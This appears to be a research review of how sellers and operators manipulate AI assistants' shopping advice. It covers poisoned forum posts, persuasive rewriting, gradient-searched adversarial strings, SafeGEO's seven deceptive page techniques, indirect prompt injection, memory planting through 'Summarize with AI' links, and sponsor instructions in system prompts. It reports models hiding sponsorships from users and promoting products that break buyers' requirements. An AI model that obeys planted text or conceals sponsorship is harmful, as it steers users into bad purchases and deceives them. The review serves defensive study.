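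The planted text reached the assistant much less often than in the main experiment (21.5% against 60.6%), but when it did, it worked nearly as often (46.5% against 50.6%). These questions were more varied than the rewordings in the main experiment, which suggests that one poisoned page reaches a much smaller share of the questions on a subject than of the ways to word a single request. Even so, the text worked in about one report in ten, which is a high rate for advice about what to put in one's body.

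Zhang says in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that moderators cannot easily identify such comments by their content alone. The simple automatic filters the team tested did not reliably catch them either.

### What is known about commercial assistants

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports in these experiments, and a current model might handle the same text differently. Zhang and colleagues chose not to attack OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web. They recorded only which pages these products cited for the 176 questions. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157), and in every topic it cited at least one such page for more than one question. For OpenAI Deep Research the share was 0.4% (3 of 748). An agent can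 read pages without citing them, so both products may have retrieved more user-generated pages than they cited.

In a larger study, *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found a similar contrast between the ordinary models. They sent 651 questions about American home internet to three assistants every day for 90 days. Gemini took 13% of its citations from Reddit alone, whereas ChatGPT took 64% of its citations from the internet providers' own websites. On this subject, a planted Reddit comment would probably have a better chance of being cited by Gemini than by ChatGPT.

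Chen and Koudas also found two obstacles that the Cornell simulation did not include. First, the pages that ChatGPT and Gemini retrieve rarely match Google or Bing results, so an attacker cannot rely on a Google search to find which page to edit. The three open agents, however, did use Google results. Second, citations drift over time, so a page that works today may be of little use to the attacker in three months. The researchers compared how often assistants cited different pages of the same website in separate two-week periods. After ten weeks, only 14% of the variation between pages was still shared for ChatGPT, and 29% for Gemini.

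### Tests with real posts

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published harmless, made-up content on the live web and later deleted it. They first asked ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Grok, 120 questions in March 2026. Each assistant's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. For every assistant, ordinary users could publish on at least six of its ten most-cited sites.

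Of the 22 platforms tested, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Reddit, the site that Google AI and Grok cited most, was an exception because new users must build up a reputation before they can post freely, and its communities delete many posts.

In April 2026, the team published 27 articles on nine platforms about an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard and a disputed opinion about programmers' jobs. Within a week, eight of the ten assistants had cited an article about the concept. Only three assistants, all Chinese, cited an article about the keyboard, which is closer to a shopping recommendation. After an assistant first cited a keyboard article, 36.4% of its answers on that topic cited one, but only 4.7% repeated an invented detail. For the engineering concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%.

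An assistant can therefore cite a page without the page influencing its answer. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, found something similar for political questions in Japan and the United States. Assistants often cited sites that are easy to publish on, but their answers tended to reflect the content of those sites poorly.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten reached at least one assistant. Over a week, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail. This is the best direct evidence that ordinary posts can reach current commercial assistants. It is weaker evidence about competitive product markets, because nobody else had written about these subjects. The study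 also did not test Reddit comments, the route that Zhang and colleagues simulated.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched comparisons about little-known travel destinations, an article on a frequently cited site always appeared in an assistant's answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The best of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no citations after a week. Germain's hot-dog article succeeded on a little-visited personal site, so using a frequently cited site helps but is not required.

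Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing articles about the invented concept four days after the team had deleted them, probably because it was using stored copies. A planted comment may therefore keep appearing in answers for a while after a moderator deletes it.

Real marketing campaigns also reach commercial assistants. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO vendor and following the accounts that published them. They identified 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms and analysed 1,985 of them, which had published about 466,000 promotional articles. On Bilibili, the platform they studied most closely, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and assistants to reach readers.

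In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants buyers' questions of the kind the articles were written to answer. Of the cited pages they could open, 4.5% came directly from the network's accounts. Counting every page that names one of the network's clients raises the share to 20%, but that figure includes honest coverage. Baidu's Wenxin was the most exposed. Network accounts wrote 18% of its cited pages, many of them on a platform that Baidu also owns. The researchers could trace none of ChatGPT's cited pages to the network's accounts or to copies of their articles, although 16% of those pages named a client.

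In a second set of questions, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and leading brands in the same categories in 68%. Clients with more articles did not appear more often. In the first set, 59% of answers named a client when at least one of their cited pages did so, compared with 15% otherwise. This association does not show that the planted articles caused the mentions, because some clients also have independent coverage that could have led the assistants to name them.

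## Once the model reads slanted text, what makes it recommend the wrong product?

After a search, an assistant has a list of candidate products and text about them, some of it from sellers. Suppose that text includes the purifier seller's page. Experiments on this step put the slanted text into the model's input every time (a 100% exposure rate), so they measure only how the text changes the model's choice.

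### Gibberish that raised a product's rank

One early method added a string of odd words and symbols to a product's catalogue entry, with no attempt to persuade the model. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) tested it in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*. They gave the open-weight model Llama-2 a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The ColdBrew Master cost $199, and the model almost never recommended it. After they added the string to the machine's entry, it became the top recommendation in most runs.

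A computer search found the string. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give every possible next token a probability. The attacker wants the answer to open with the target in first place, so the search tries to make this number small:

loss = −log(probability that the answer begins with "1." and the target's name).

The search starts from a row of placeholder symbols. The model's gradients are used to estimate how replacing the token at each position would change the loss. The program picks a position at random, swaps in one of the tokens estimated to lower the loss most, and repeats. The ColdBrew Master reached first place within 100 rounds. The procedure doesn't reward words that make sense, so the result looks like gibberish to a person.

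The method is limited in practice because computing gradients requires the model's internal weights, which the purifier seller cannot get for ChatGPT. Kumar and Lakkaraju note that in earlier work on bypassing safety rules, similar strings made using other models also worked on GPT-4, but they tested their own strings only on Llama-2.

The strings were also unreliable when the researchers shuffled the order of the products. The ColdBrew Master's string improved its rank in only about 40% of 200 tests. For a cheaper machine that usually came second, the string was about as likely to lower its rank as to raise it. Shuffling the products during the search for the strings made them more reliable.

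### Why later attacks use fluent text

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description, including this one, by measuring where an item ranks in a list. It is unrelated to the earlier GEO-bench, which measures how visible a source is in an AI answer and comes from the 2024 study by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced the idea of GEO.

Nimase and colleagues used lists of 7 to 10 items, mostly products, and made each of the 729 items the target once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, ranked each list before and after the edit. They scored the change as

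rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1).

Moving from last to first scores 1, and moving up one place in a list of ten scores 0.11.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Average rank gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's gradient search (30 targets only) | The model's weights | 0.013 | 0% |
| Two later gradient searches | The model's weights | 0.026 and 0.031 | 6% and 10% |
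| A persuasive addition that a language model writes in one attempt | No access | 0.053 | 7% |
| A full rewrite that combines several persuasive styles | No access | 0.125 | 22% |
| Repeated attempts, keeping the additions that rank best | The ability to query the ranker | 0.179 | 24% |

Gradient searches had the most access to the model but did worst. Each search had tuned its string to one prompt, and Nimase and colleagues tested the string under another, because a real attacker would not know the shop's prompt. A string tuned to the right prompt might do better. Fluent text depended less on the exact prompt, and it also evades filters that detect gibberish.

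The two best methods were repeated attempts and the full rewrite. Repeated attempts did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They took an average of 74 queries per target, whereas a seller can produce the rewrite with one request to a chatbot.

Eight of the rewriting styles in this test come from Aggarwal and colleagues. Those that made text look like evidence raised the target's rank much more than those that made it clearer. Adding quotations, citations or statistics, or using an authoritative tone, produced gains of 0.083 to 0.105. Smoother prose, simpler language, technical terms and unusual words gained 0.02 or less.

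The additions did not necessarily make the descriptions more relevant. Nimase and colleagues also used a cross-encoder, a ranker that scores how well each description matches the query without comparing it with the others. With this ranker, quotations lowered the target's rank (−0.103) and citations barely changed it (0.004). The cross-encoder is only one model and does not measure true relevance, but the difference suggests that language models give weight to signs of support that a matching program does not.

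The order of these gains is more certain than their sizes, which vary with the model and the test script. GPT-4o-mini was harder to influence than Llama, and no method gained more than 0.099 with it. One set of gradient strings gained 0.25 under its inventors' test script but 0.05 under the shared one, so gains from different papers are not comparable.

A rise in rank doesn't always harm the user, either. The requests in this benchmark named only a type of item, with no budget or other requirement, so a promoted product could have suited the user just as well.

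### One altered page among 22

SafeGEO, Wen and colleagues' test set, adds the missing requirements. Its 600 requests cover air purifiers, baby monitors, office chairs, carry-on backpacks, headphones and AI tools that transcribe meetings. For each request, ChatGPT's shopping research tool found about 20 candidates and the pages a careful buyer might read. The researchers replaced the product and company names with invented ones and gave the tested model 22 documents.

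For each request, they then picked three targets at random from the candidates that were not the best choice. Of the 1,800 targets, 97.4% failed at least one firm requirement. GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-line seller's page for each target. In the control, this page made only supported claims and stated the relevant drawback. Each attack changed only certain lines of one target's page. The request, the candidates and all the other documents stayed the same, so the model's input still included any document that contradicted the seller.

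The attacks use seven techniques, which fall into three groups:

- Content manipulation changes what the page claims or leaves out. The purifier seller could claim that a "HEPA-like" filter is true HEPA, omit the filter grade, or fill the page with awards that have nothing to do with asthma.
- Epistemic framing changes how well supported the claims appear. The seller's page might pose as an independent buyer's guide, or mention ratings and benchmarks that do not test the filter.
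- Model-facing changes affect how the text presents itself to the model. The page might repeat the buyer's terms in a question-and-answer format, or tell AI assistants to rank the purifier first.

Seven of the 22 attacks use a single technique, and seven combine techniques within or across the groups. The other eight, which Wen and colleagues call realistic, imitate pages a seller might publish, such as an FAQ or a comparison note.

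A target counts as promoted if it ranks higher under attack than in the control. The promotion is harmful if the target is worse than the best product or fails a firm requirement. Wen and colleagues compare products by a utility score, which is higher when a product meets a larger share of the buyer's firm requirements and better fits their other preferences. The score falls when evidence is missing or conflicting, or when the product raises safety or privacy concerns. The tested models never saw these scores.

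GPT-5.5 also produced the labels behind the scores, so Wen and colleagues had two people label 60 cases independently. When judging whether a product met a requirement, one person agreed with GPT-5.5 79% of the time and the other 75%, while the two agreed with each other 77% of the time. The labels are imperfect, but GPT-5.5 agreed with each person about as often as they agreed with each other. The top-three rate doesn't depend on these labels, because it only records where the target ranked.

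### How often the unsuitable product won

The table gives averages over the eight realistic attacks, with the truthful page as the control.

| Model | Top-three rate, control | Top-three rate, attack | First choice breaks a firm requirement, control | First choice breaks a firm requirement, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
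| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

Averaged over all 22 attacks, the top-three rates were lower, at 56.0% for Gemma, 58.0% for Qwen, 86.3% for Devstral and 63.4% for DeepSeek. The attacks added only about 20 words to roughly 3,900 words of source text, so the extra length of the slanted pages does not explain the effect.

The attacks usually added a bad product without removing the good ones. With Gemma, the share of answers with a best-rated product in the top three fell only from 71.2% to 67.9%. DeepSeek had the largest fall, from 67.7% to 57.7%. Buyers who compare all three suggestions therefore still have a fair chance of finding a good one, but those who take the first usually get a product that breaks a requirement.

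The results also vary by product category, though attacks succeeded in every category. With Gemma, the target reached the top three in 95.1% of attacked cases for office chairs, 62.8% for purifiers and 48.5% for backpacks. With Qwen, it did so in 65.8% of cases for chairs and 81.5% for backpacks.

### From a misleading line to a bad recommendation

In one of the purifier cases, the buyer's requirements included true HEPA filtration. When the target purifier's page was truthful, Gemma left it out of the top three, explaining that there was no verified record of true HEPA filtration. The attacked page omitted this drawback and presented the purifier's good points as answers to common questions. Gemma then ranked the purifier first, citing its $152 price, ozone-free operation and usability. Gemma didn't mention this purifier's filter, but it recommended the second- and third-ranked purifiers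 partly for their HEPA filters.

In another case, Gemma ranked an office chair first even though it cost more than the buyer's budget. Its answer included a correct warning that the seller controlled the page, but the ranking did not reflect that warning.

Wen and colleagues chose such cases because the attack had fully succeeded, so the cases do not show how often each mistake happens. To measure that, they compared Gemma's answers to the same request with and without the attack. They traced a pathway in which Gemma cites a misleading line, misses the product's defect, and then promotes the product.

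When the attack had shifted Gemma's citations to misleading evidence, Gemma missed the defect in 54.1% of the pairs, compared with 6.7% otherwise. The target entered the top three in 92.8% of pairs when Gemma missed the defect, and still did in 58.6% when Gemma recognized it.

The complete pathway accounts for 49.7% of the target's entries into the top three. In the rest, the model made a different mistake, such as detecting the defect but giving it too little weight. DeepSeek often did this. Its citations covered 68.3% of the evidence that contradicted the sellers, yet it promoted most of the targets.

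The order of cause and effect is uncertain. Across the 22 attacks, the more often Gemma cited misleading lines, the more often the target reached the top three, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). But a model that has already chosen a product will tend to cite that product's page, so some of the citations may follow from the choice. Still, the targets did less well when the researchers made the models check the evidence for each product before ranking, which supports the proposed pathway.

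### Misleading evidence works without a command

An assistant has to do more than ignore commands in web pages. The standard request in SafeGEO already included instructions for the models to ignore such commands and not to treat vague marketing language as strong support. The next table gives the top-three rate when the seller's page used only one technique.

| The only change to the seller's page | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral | DeepSeek |
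|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (truthful page) | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 4.6% |
| A command to AI assistants | 19.2% | 21.7% | 83.2% | 42.4% |
| Awards and popularity | 42.2% | 28.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| A false claim to meet the requirement | 44.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 56.8% |
| The look of an independent source | 47.3% | 49.1% | 83.1% | 54.4% |
| Ratings or benchmarks that prove nothing relevant | 52.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
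| More prominence for the product | 62.5% | 72.8% | 85.6% | 70.9% |
| Leaving out the drawback | 68.9% | 55.3% | 80.4% | 67.8% |

The command was the weakest technique for Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Leaving out the drawback worked better than lying about it for every model except Qwen. This makes the attack harder to detect, because a page can omit a drawback without saying anything false.

Misleading evidence works because a recommender has to use the claims on web pages to choose a product. It doesn't need commands in a product page, so it can ignore them. But it can reject a false claim about a filter only by comparing the claim with other sources and considering who wrote each one. To notice an omission, it has to check the page against everything the buyer asked for.

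How the text is written also matters, at least for some models. Wen and colleagues argue that attacks do most harm when the page reads like a coherent source that an assistant might trust. Two of their attacks combine a command with added prominence, one in a plain version and the other in a realistic page. Gemma's top-three rate was 20.6% for the plain version and 76.3% for the realistic page. DeepSeek's rates were nearly equal, at 52.0% and 51.3%, so coherence does not explain the effect in every model.

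*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from closed models. Its benchmark, BiasRecBench, includes 200 shopping cases with five products each. One product meets all the buyer's requirements, and each of the others misses exactly one. The researchers altered the description of one inferior product and counted how often the model still chose the right product.

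| Model | Correct before and after a claim of high sales | Correct before and after a command to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 62.5% | 86.5% → 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% → 55.5% | 92.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% → 66.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% → 71.0% | 89.5% → 88.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro often obeyed the command, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not. Yet the sales claim misled Gemini 3 Pro at least as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Misleading evidence can therefore still mislead a model that resists commands. Small differences in this table mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's score on unaltered shopping cases ranged from 72.0% to 94.0% between tests.

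### Does slanted text matter when one product is clearly better?

BiasRecBench deliberately used close competitors. To test a wider gap, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between job applicants on three criteria (education, skills and experience). When the other applicants missed one criterion, a made-up recommendation from an authority lowered the share of correct choices from 85.0% to 73.5%. When they missed two, the share was 98.5% without the recommendation and 99.0% with it. With the wider gap, even a command to hire the weaker applicant had no effect.

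SafeGEO seems to contradict the hiring result. In its reference order, 97.4% of the targets ranked below fifth, yet they still often reached the top three. One possible reason is that the hiring test added praise but left the weaker applicant's shortcomings visible. Many SafeGEO attacks hid the defect, and the model had to find it in one of 21 other documents. An obviously worse product may therefore be hard to promote unless the seller hides its defect. The two tests also used different models, and the hiring result comes from GPT-4o alone.

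In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a short claim could offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence such as a best-seller claim to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

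At equal prices, six of the cues each won at least 95% of the choices, so they appeared equally strong. But the price increase needed to cancel them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, which would be about $3 to $39 on the $180 purifier.

If two products are otherwise the same, it is reasonable to prefer the one that more customers have bought, provided the claim is true. But a seller can make that claim for free, whereas a real discount of the same value would reduce the seller's income on every sale. Some of the cues added no information. Saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product, rather than that one in ten returns it, was worth one of the largest premiums.

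The top-three rate cannot show which attack is strongest when several succeed nearly every time, as they do with Devstral in this experiment.

### What the tests leave out

SafeGEO puts the target on the shortlist and its page in the input, but a seller on the live web can't count on either. The seller's page is synthetic, although the other documents come from real web pages. Because the names are invented, the models also can't use brand information from their training. That information might protect buyers from an unknown seller, or it might make a dishonest page from a famous brand more convincing.

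The order and number of documents also changed the results. Wen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's top-three rate was 75.9% when the slanted page came first and 58.4% when it came last. With only five documents in the input, the rate rose to 99.3%. The rates in the tables apply to one arrangement, so a shop or search service that supplies the text differently could see higher or lower rates.

The choice of models is a larger limitation. Gemma, Qwen and Devstral are mid-sized open-weight models, and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off. The test did not include the strongest closed models. In 2024 work cited by Buecheler and colleagues, specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit those of competitors, but work that old is weak evidence about current models.

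*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a market for software tools. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted as buyers, choosing among ten real tools that collect data from Amazon and ten more for Instagram. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer each one. The buyers saw only short descriptions of the tools. AI agents acting for the sellers rewrote these descriptions over many rounds, with no instruction except to get their tool selected more often.

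Five different models played the sellers. With four of them, the sellers claimed more and more in their descriptions, but the buyers mostly kept choosing tools that worked. When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the sellers, the final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence. The sellers also copied each other until the buyers could no longer tell the tools apart by their descriptions. The buyers then chose largely by position in the list, and their success rate on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% that random choice would give. On the Instagram questions, it fell from 77% to 40%.

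So false descriptions can mislead strong closed models too, but the failure differs from the one in SafeGEO. The buyers had no reviews or specifications to check the descriptions against, so better reasoning could not have told them which tools worked. The SafeGEO models often had contradicting evidence but used it badly. It remains unclear how much better the strongest closed models would do with such evidence. Other researchers can check this using the test cases that Wen and colleagues released, which include a smaller set of 600 for quick trials. The smaller set uses the three attacks that worked best on DeepSeek, so it tests how a model handles strong attacks rather than average ones.

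## Can a hidden instruction or a saved memory bias later advice?

Text on a web page can also give an assistant a direct command. In Wen and colleagues' shopping tests, a command promoted a product less effectively than misleading evidence did for three of the four models. But a command that makes the assistant store something can affect conversations long after the assistant has read the page. The company running the assistant can also put a command in the system prompt, which developers train models to obey.

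### Why a model can take text for an instruction

Ordinary software usually keeps its code separate from the data it processes. A language model receives all its input, including instructions and web pages, as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give a web page less authority than the user. But the model learns this distinction from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to apply it every time.

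Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of *indirect* prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves malicious text on a page that somebody else's assistant would read. Earlier work had assumed that the assistant's own user typed the malicious text. The researchers compared reading such a page to running an untrusted program. They tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, and found that instructions in a part of the page that visitors could not see changed its answers. They also warned that attackers could use the method to slip undisclosed advertisements into answers.

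In another demonstration, the researchers gave a mock assistant built on GPT-4 a simple memory for notes. An injection made the assistant save part of the attack in that memory. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then began following the injection again. The planted text only made it talk like a pirate, and the researchers did not measure how often the method worked.

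Some real web pages now contain commands to AI systems, but they are rare. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found such injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). They confirmed 15,387 injections across this search and two other sources. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations, while many others were meant to protect a site's content or expose AI bots. Around 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

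These commands seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was 0.2 to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. A hidden command is therefore an unreliable way to change a single answer, but one that reaches an assistant's memory needs to succeed only once to influence later answers.

### From a button to a stored preference

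In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Applied to the purifier seller, the method has four steps:

1. The seller adds the button to a blog post about clean air, or emails people a link that does the same thing.
2. A reader clicks, and the link opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests the summary, then tells the assistant to remember the seller as a trusted source.
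3. The assistant writes the summary and may also save the line about the seller.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks which purifier to buy. The assistant adds the saved line to its input as if it were the reader's own preference, and may favour the seller.

The instruction arrives in the user's own message, so a safeguard that only tells the model to distrust web pages would not catch it. The user also gets the promised summary and has little reason to suspect anything else.

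Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than scammers, and one sold security products. Free tools, including website plugins, create the buttons, so a company needs little technical skill to add them.

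Most of the prompts Microsoft published are instructions to remember a site as a source to cite or consult. The most aggressive ones put entire passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Many of the sites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust the whole site might also trust what strangers write there.

Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how often they changed anyone's advice. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The figure of 50 counts distinct prompts rather than messages or clicks, and leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the emails.

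### How to look for planted memories

A prefilled link contains its prompt, so an organisation can search its logs for suspicious prompts. Microsoft published three such searches, covering emails, Teams messages and recorded clicks. Each finds links to well-known assistants, decodes the prompt and flags words such as "remember", "trusted", "authoritative", "future" and "cite". The search of recorded clicks is the most useful because it shows who followed a link, but a click does not prove that the assistant stored anything.

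The searches miss every route that does not use a link, such as a hidden instruction in a document or a prompt that the user pastes in. They also miss assistants that are not on the list and prompts that are in another language or worded differently. An employer's logs do not cover what employees click on their own devices.

Harmless links can match too. The word list would flag a shared prompt about the future of solar power, a request to cite sources, or a teacher's link asking for ways to remember vocabulary. Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate, but the web survey by Khodayari and colleagues suggests that many matches could be false alarms. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, which are much more specific than single words. In their main source, a public archive of web pages, only 43% of 27,860 matches were real injections. Common false alarms included tutorials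 and documentation. Prefilled links could have a quite different rate because they contain requests rather than articles.

Microsoft advises users to open the list of saved memories in their assistant's settings and delete any they don't remember creating. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, but a biased model may give a plausible explanation that omits the memory behind the recommendation.

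Reviewing memories in ChatGPT has become less straightforward. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes a new system that builds memories in the background from many conversations, without needing an explicit request to remember something. Under the original system, ChatGPT saved memories only during a chat and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request. OpenAI says users can see and correct a summary of the main things ChatGPT knows about them. Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* reports that the summary is under the personalization settings.

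This could help or hurt an attacker. The system might store a planted preference from a prompt that contains none of the words on Microsoft's list, and a summary might blend that preference with genuine ones. But the summary might instead leave out a line that appeared in only one conversation.

### How often planted memories work

Researchers reported very high success rates in early experiments. One team that attacked agents with memory claimed to have planted its text over 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that the early experiments largely used idealised settings.

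*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models under more realistic assumptions. The attacker could not see or edit the user's memory, and could only add a passage to a document the user gave the assistant, such as a news article or a legal filing. The passage was meant to make the assistant save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drink. One language model wrote the passage and another criticised its failures, until the same template worked across many documents and false facts.

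For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and let it influence the answer. So, approximately,

share of later conversations affected = storage rate × retrieval rate × use rate.

The researchers tested each stage separately because a model that rarely stored the memory would otherwise have left too few cases for the later stages. The table covers tests in which false preferences and beliefs were followed by questions on a related subject.

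| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

Over all three stages, the false memory influenced 41.0 to 73.9% of conversations on a related subject, but at most 1% of those on an unrelated one. A planted memory about a purifier brand would therefore often affect answers about air quality but almost never answers about tax. This limit doesn't hinder a seller, who only needs to influence answers about the product.

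Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant. Even a crude method worked on some models. When a made-up user review contained the false fact, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek stored it in 62 to 79% of cases, the two GPT models in less than 5%, and Claude in none.

The storage rates in the table come from assistants that choose what to save. When a separate program chose the memories, the rates fell to between 13.6% (Claude) and 86.4% (DeepSeek). GPT-5.5 also stored less when the researchers ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. So the risk depends on the assistant's design as well as the model.

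The researchers also tried 25 attacks on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, these results show that the method also works on real products, but they don't measure how often a new attempt would work. They also don't measure whether the stored memories affected later advice.

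*MemPoison* (2026) found broadly similar effects in ten agents, where poisoned memories moved answers to the attacker's target in 55 to 67% of cases. Text from tools or other agents had more effect than text in the user's input. If the same holds for consumer assistants, planting a memory through a document may work better than planting it through the buttons Microsoft found, which put their instruction in the user's message.

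### Crowded memories and copies

The effect can be much weaker when the agent has many other things to remember. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents long series of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. They planted an instruction once, in one tool's result, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna with one of five memory systems.

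Four of the memory systems stored a basic version of the instruction in at least about 98% of runs, but the agent carried it out in only 8 to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. When another model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, the range rose to 9 to 46%.

Yang and colleagues then filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations before running a series that mixed all four kinds of task. The agent carried out the instruction in 0 to 5.3% of later tasks, less than in the same mixed series without the earlier conversations. The planted text was usually still in memory, but the agent had many other entries it could retrieve instead. Someone who has used an assistant for years may therefore be harder to influence this way than a new user.

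A low rate per task can still affect many series of tasks. With a memory system called Memora, the agent carried out the instruction in 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the series. The benchmark set one goal for the attacker in each kind of work, so it measures how often agents follow planted instructions in general rather than the effect on product advice.

Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that retrieves the instruction may copy it into its notes on the next task and later retrieve those notes. With the basic instruction, agents retrieved such a copy, with or without the original, in 18 to 40% of the tasks where they retrieved any poisoned text. Deleting one suspicious entry may therefore not remove the bias. Restricting what enters memory avoids this problem but has other drawbacks.

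### When the operator writes the instruction

The company running an assistant can instruct it in the system prompt to favour a sponsor, without planting a saved memory. A user who checks their saved memories will find no sign of the instruction.

There is no public evidence that the large general assistants do this. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the companies' official documentation as of May 2026 and found a cautious pattern of clearly labelled sponsored units, with no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the generated text. The experiments on sponsorship therefore show how models behave when an operator gives them such an instruction, but they don't measure how often operators do so.

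Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but did not require it. In one experiment, the user asked for a recommendation and the model chose between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

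In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. All the models did so at least some of the time, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The ranges in the table cover richer and poorer users, with and without step-by-step reasoning where the researchers tested both.

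| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Of these five models, Claude recommended the sponsored flight least often but was the most likely to hide the sponsorship. Grok did the reverse. A test that measures only which product a model recommends would therefore miss hidden sponsorships.

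Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, such as a wrong price or duration. Some models instead influenced the choice by leaving out the price, which happened in 21% of cases on average, mostly with weaker models. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote sponsored books used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for those books than for others, and wrote about 67 more words about each. They added caveats and warnings 55 points more often for the other books, and rarely fabricated information. Models that had to disclose the sponsorship sometimes presented it as a sign of quality.

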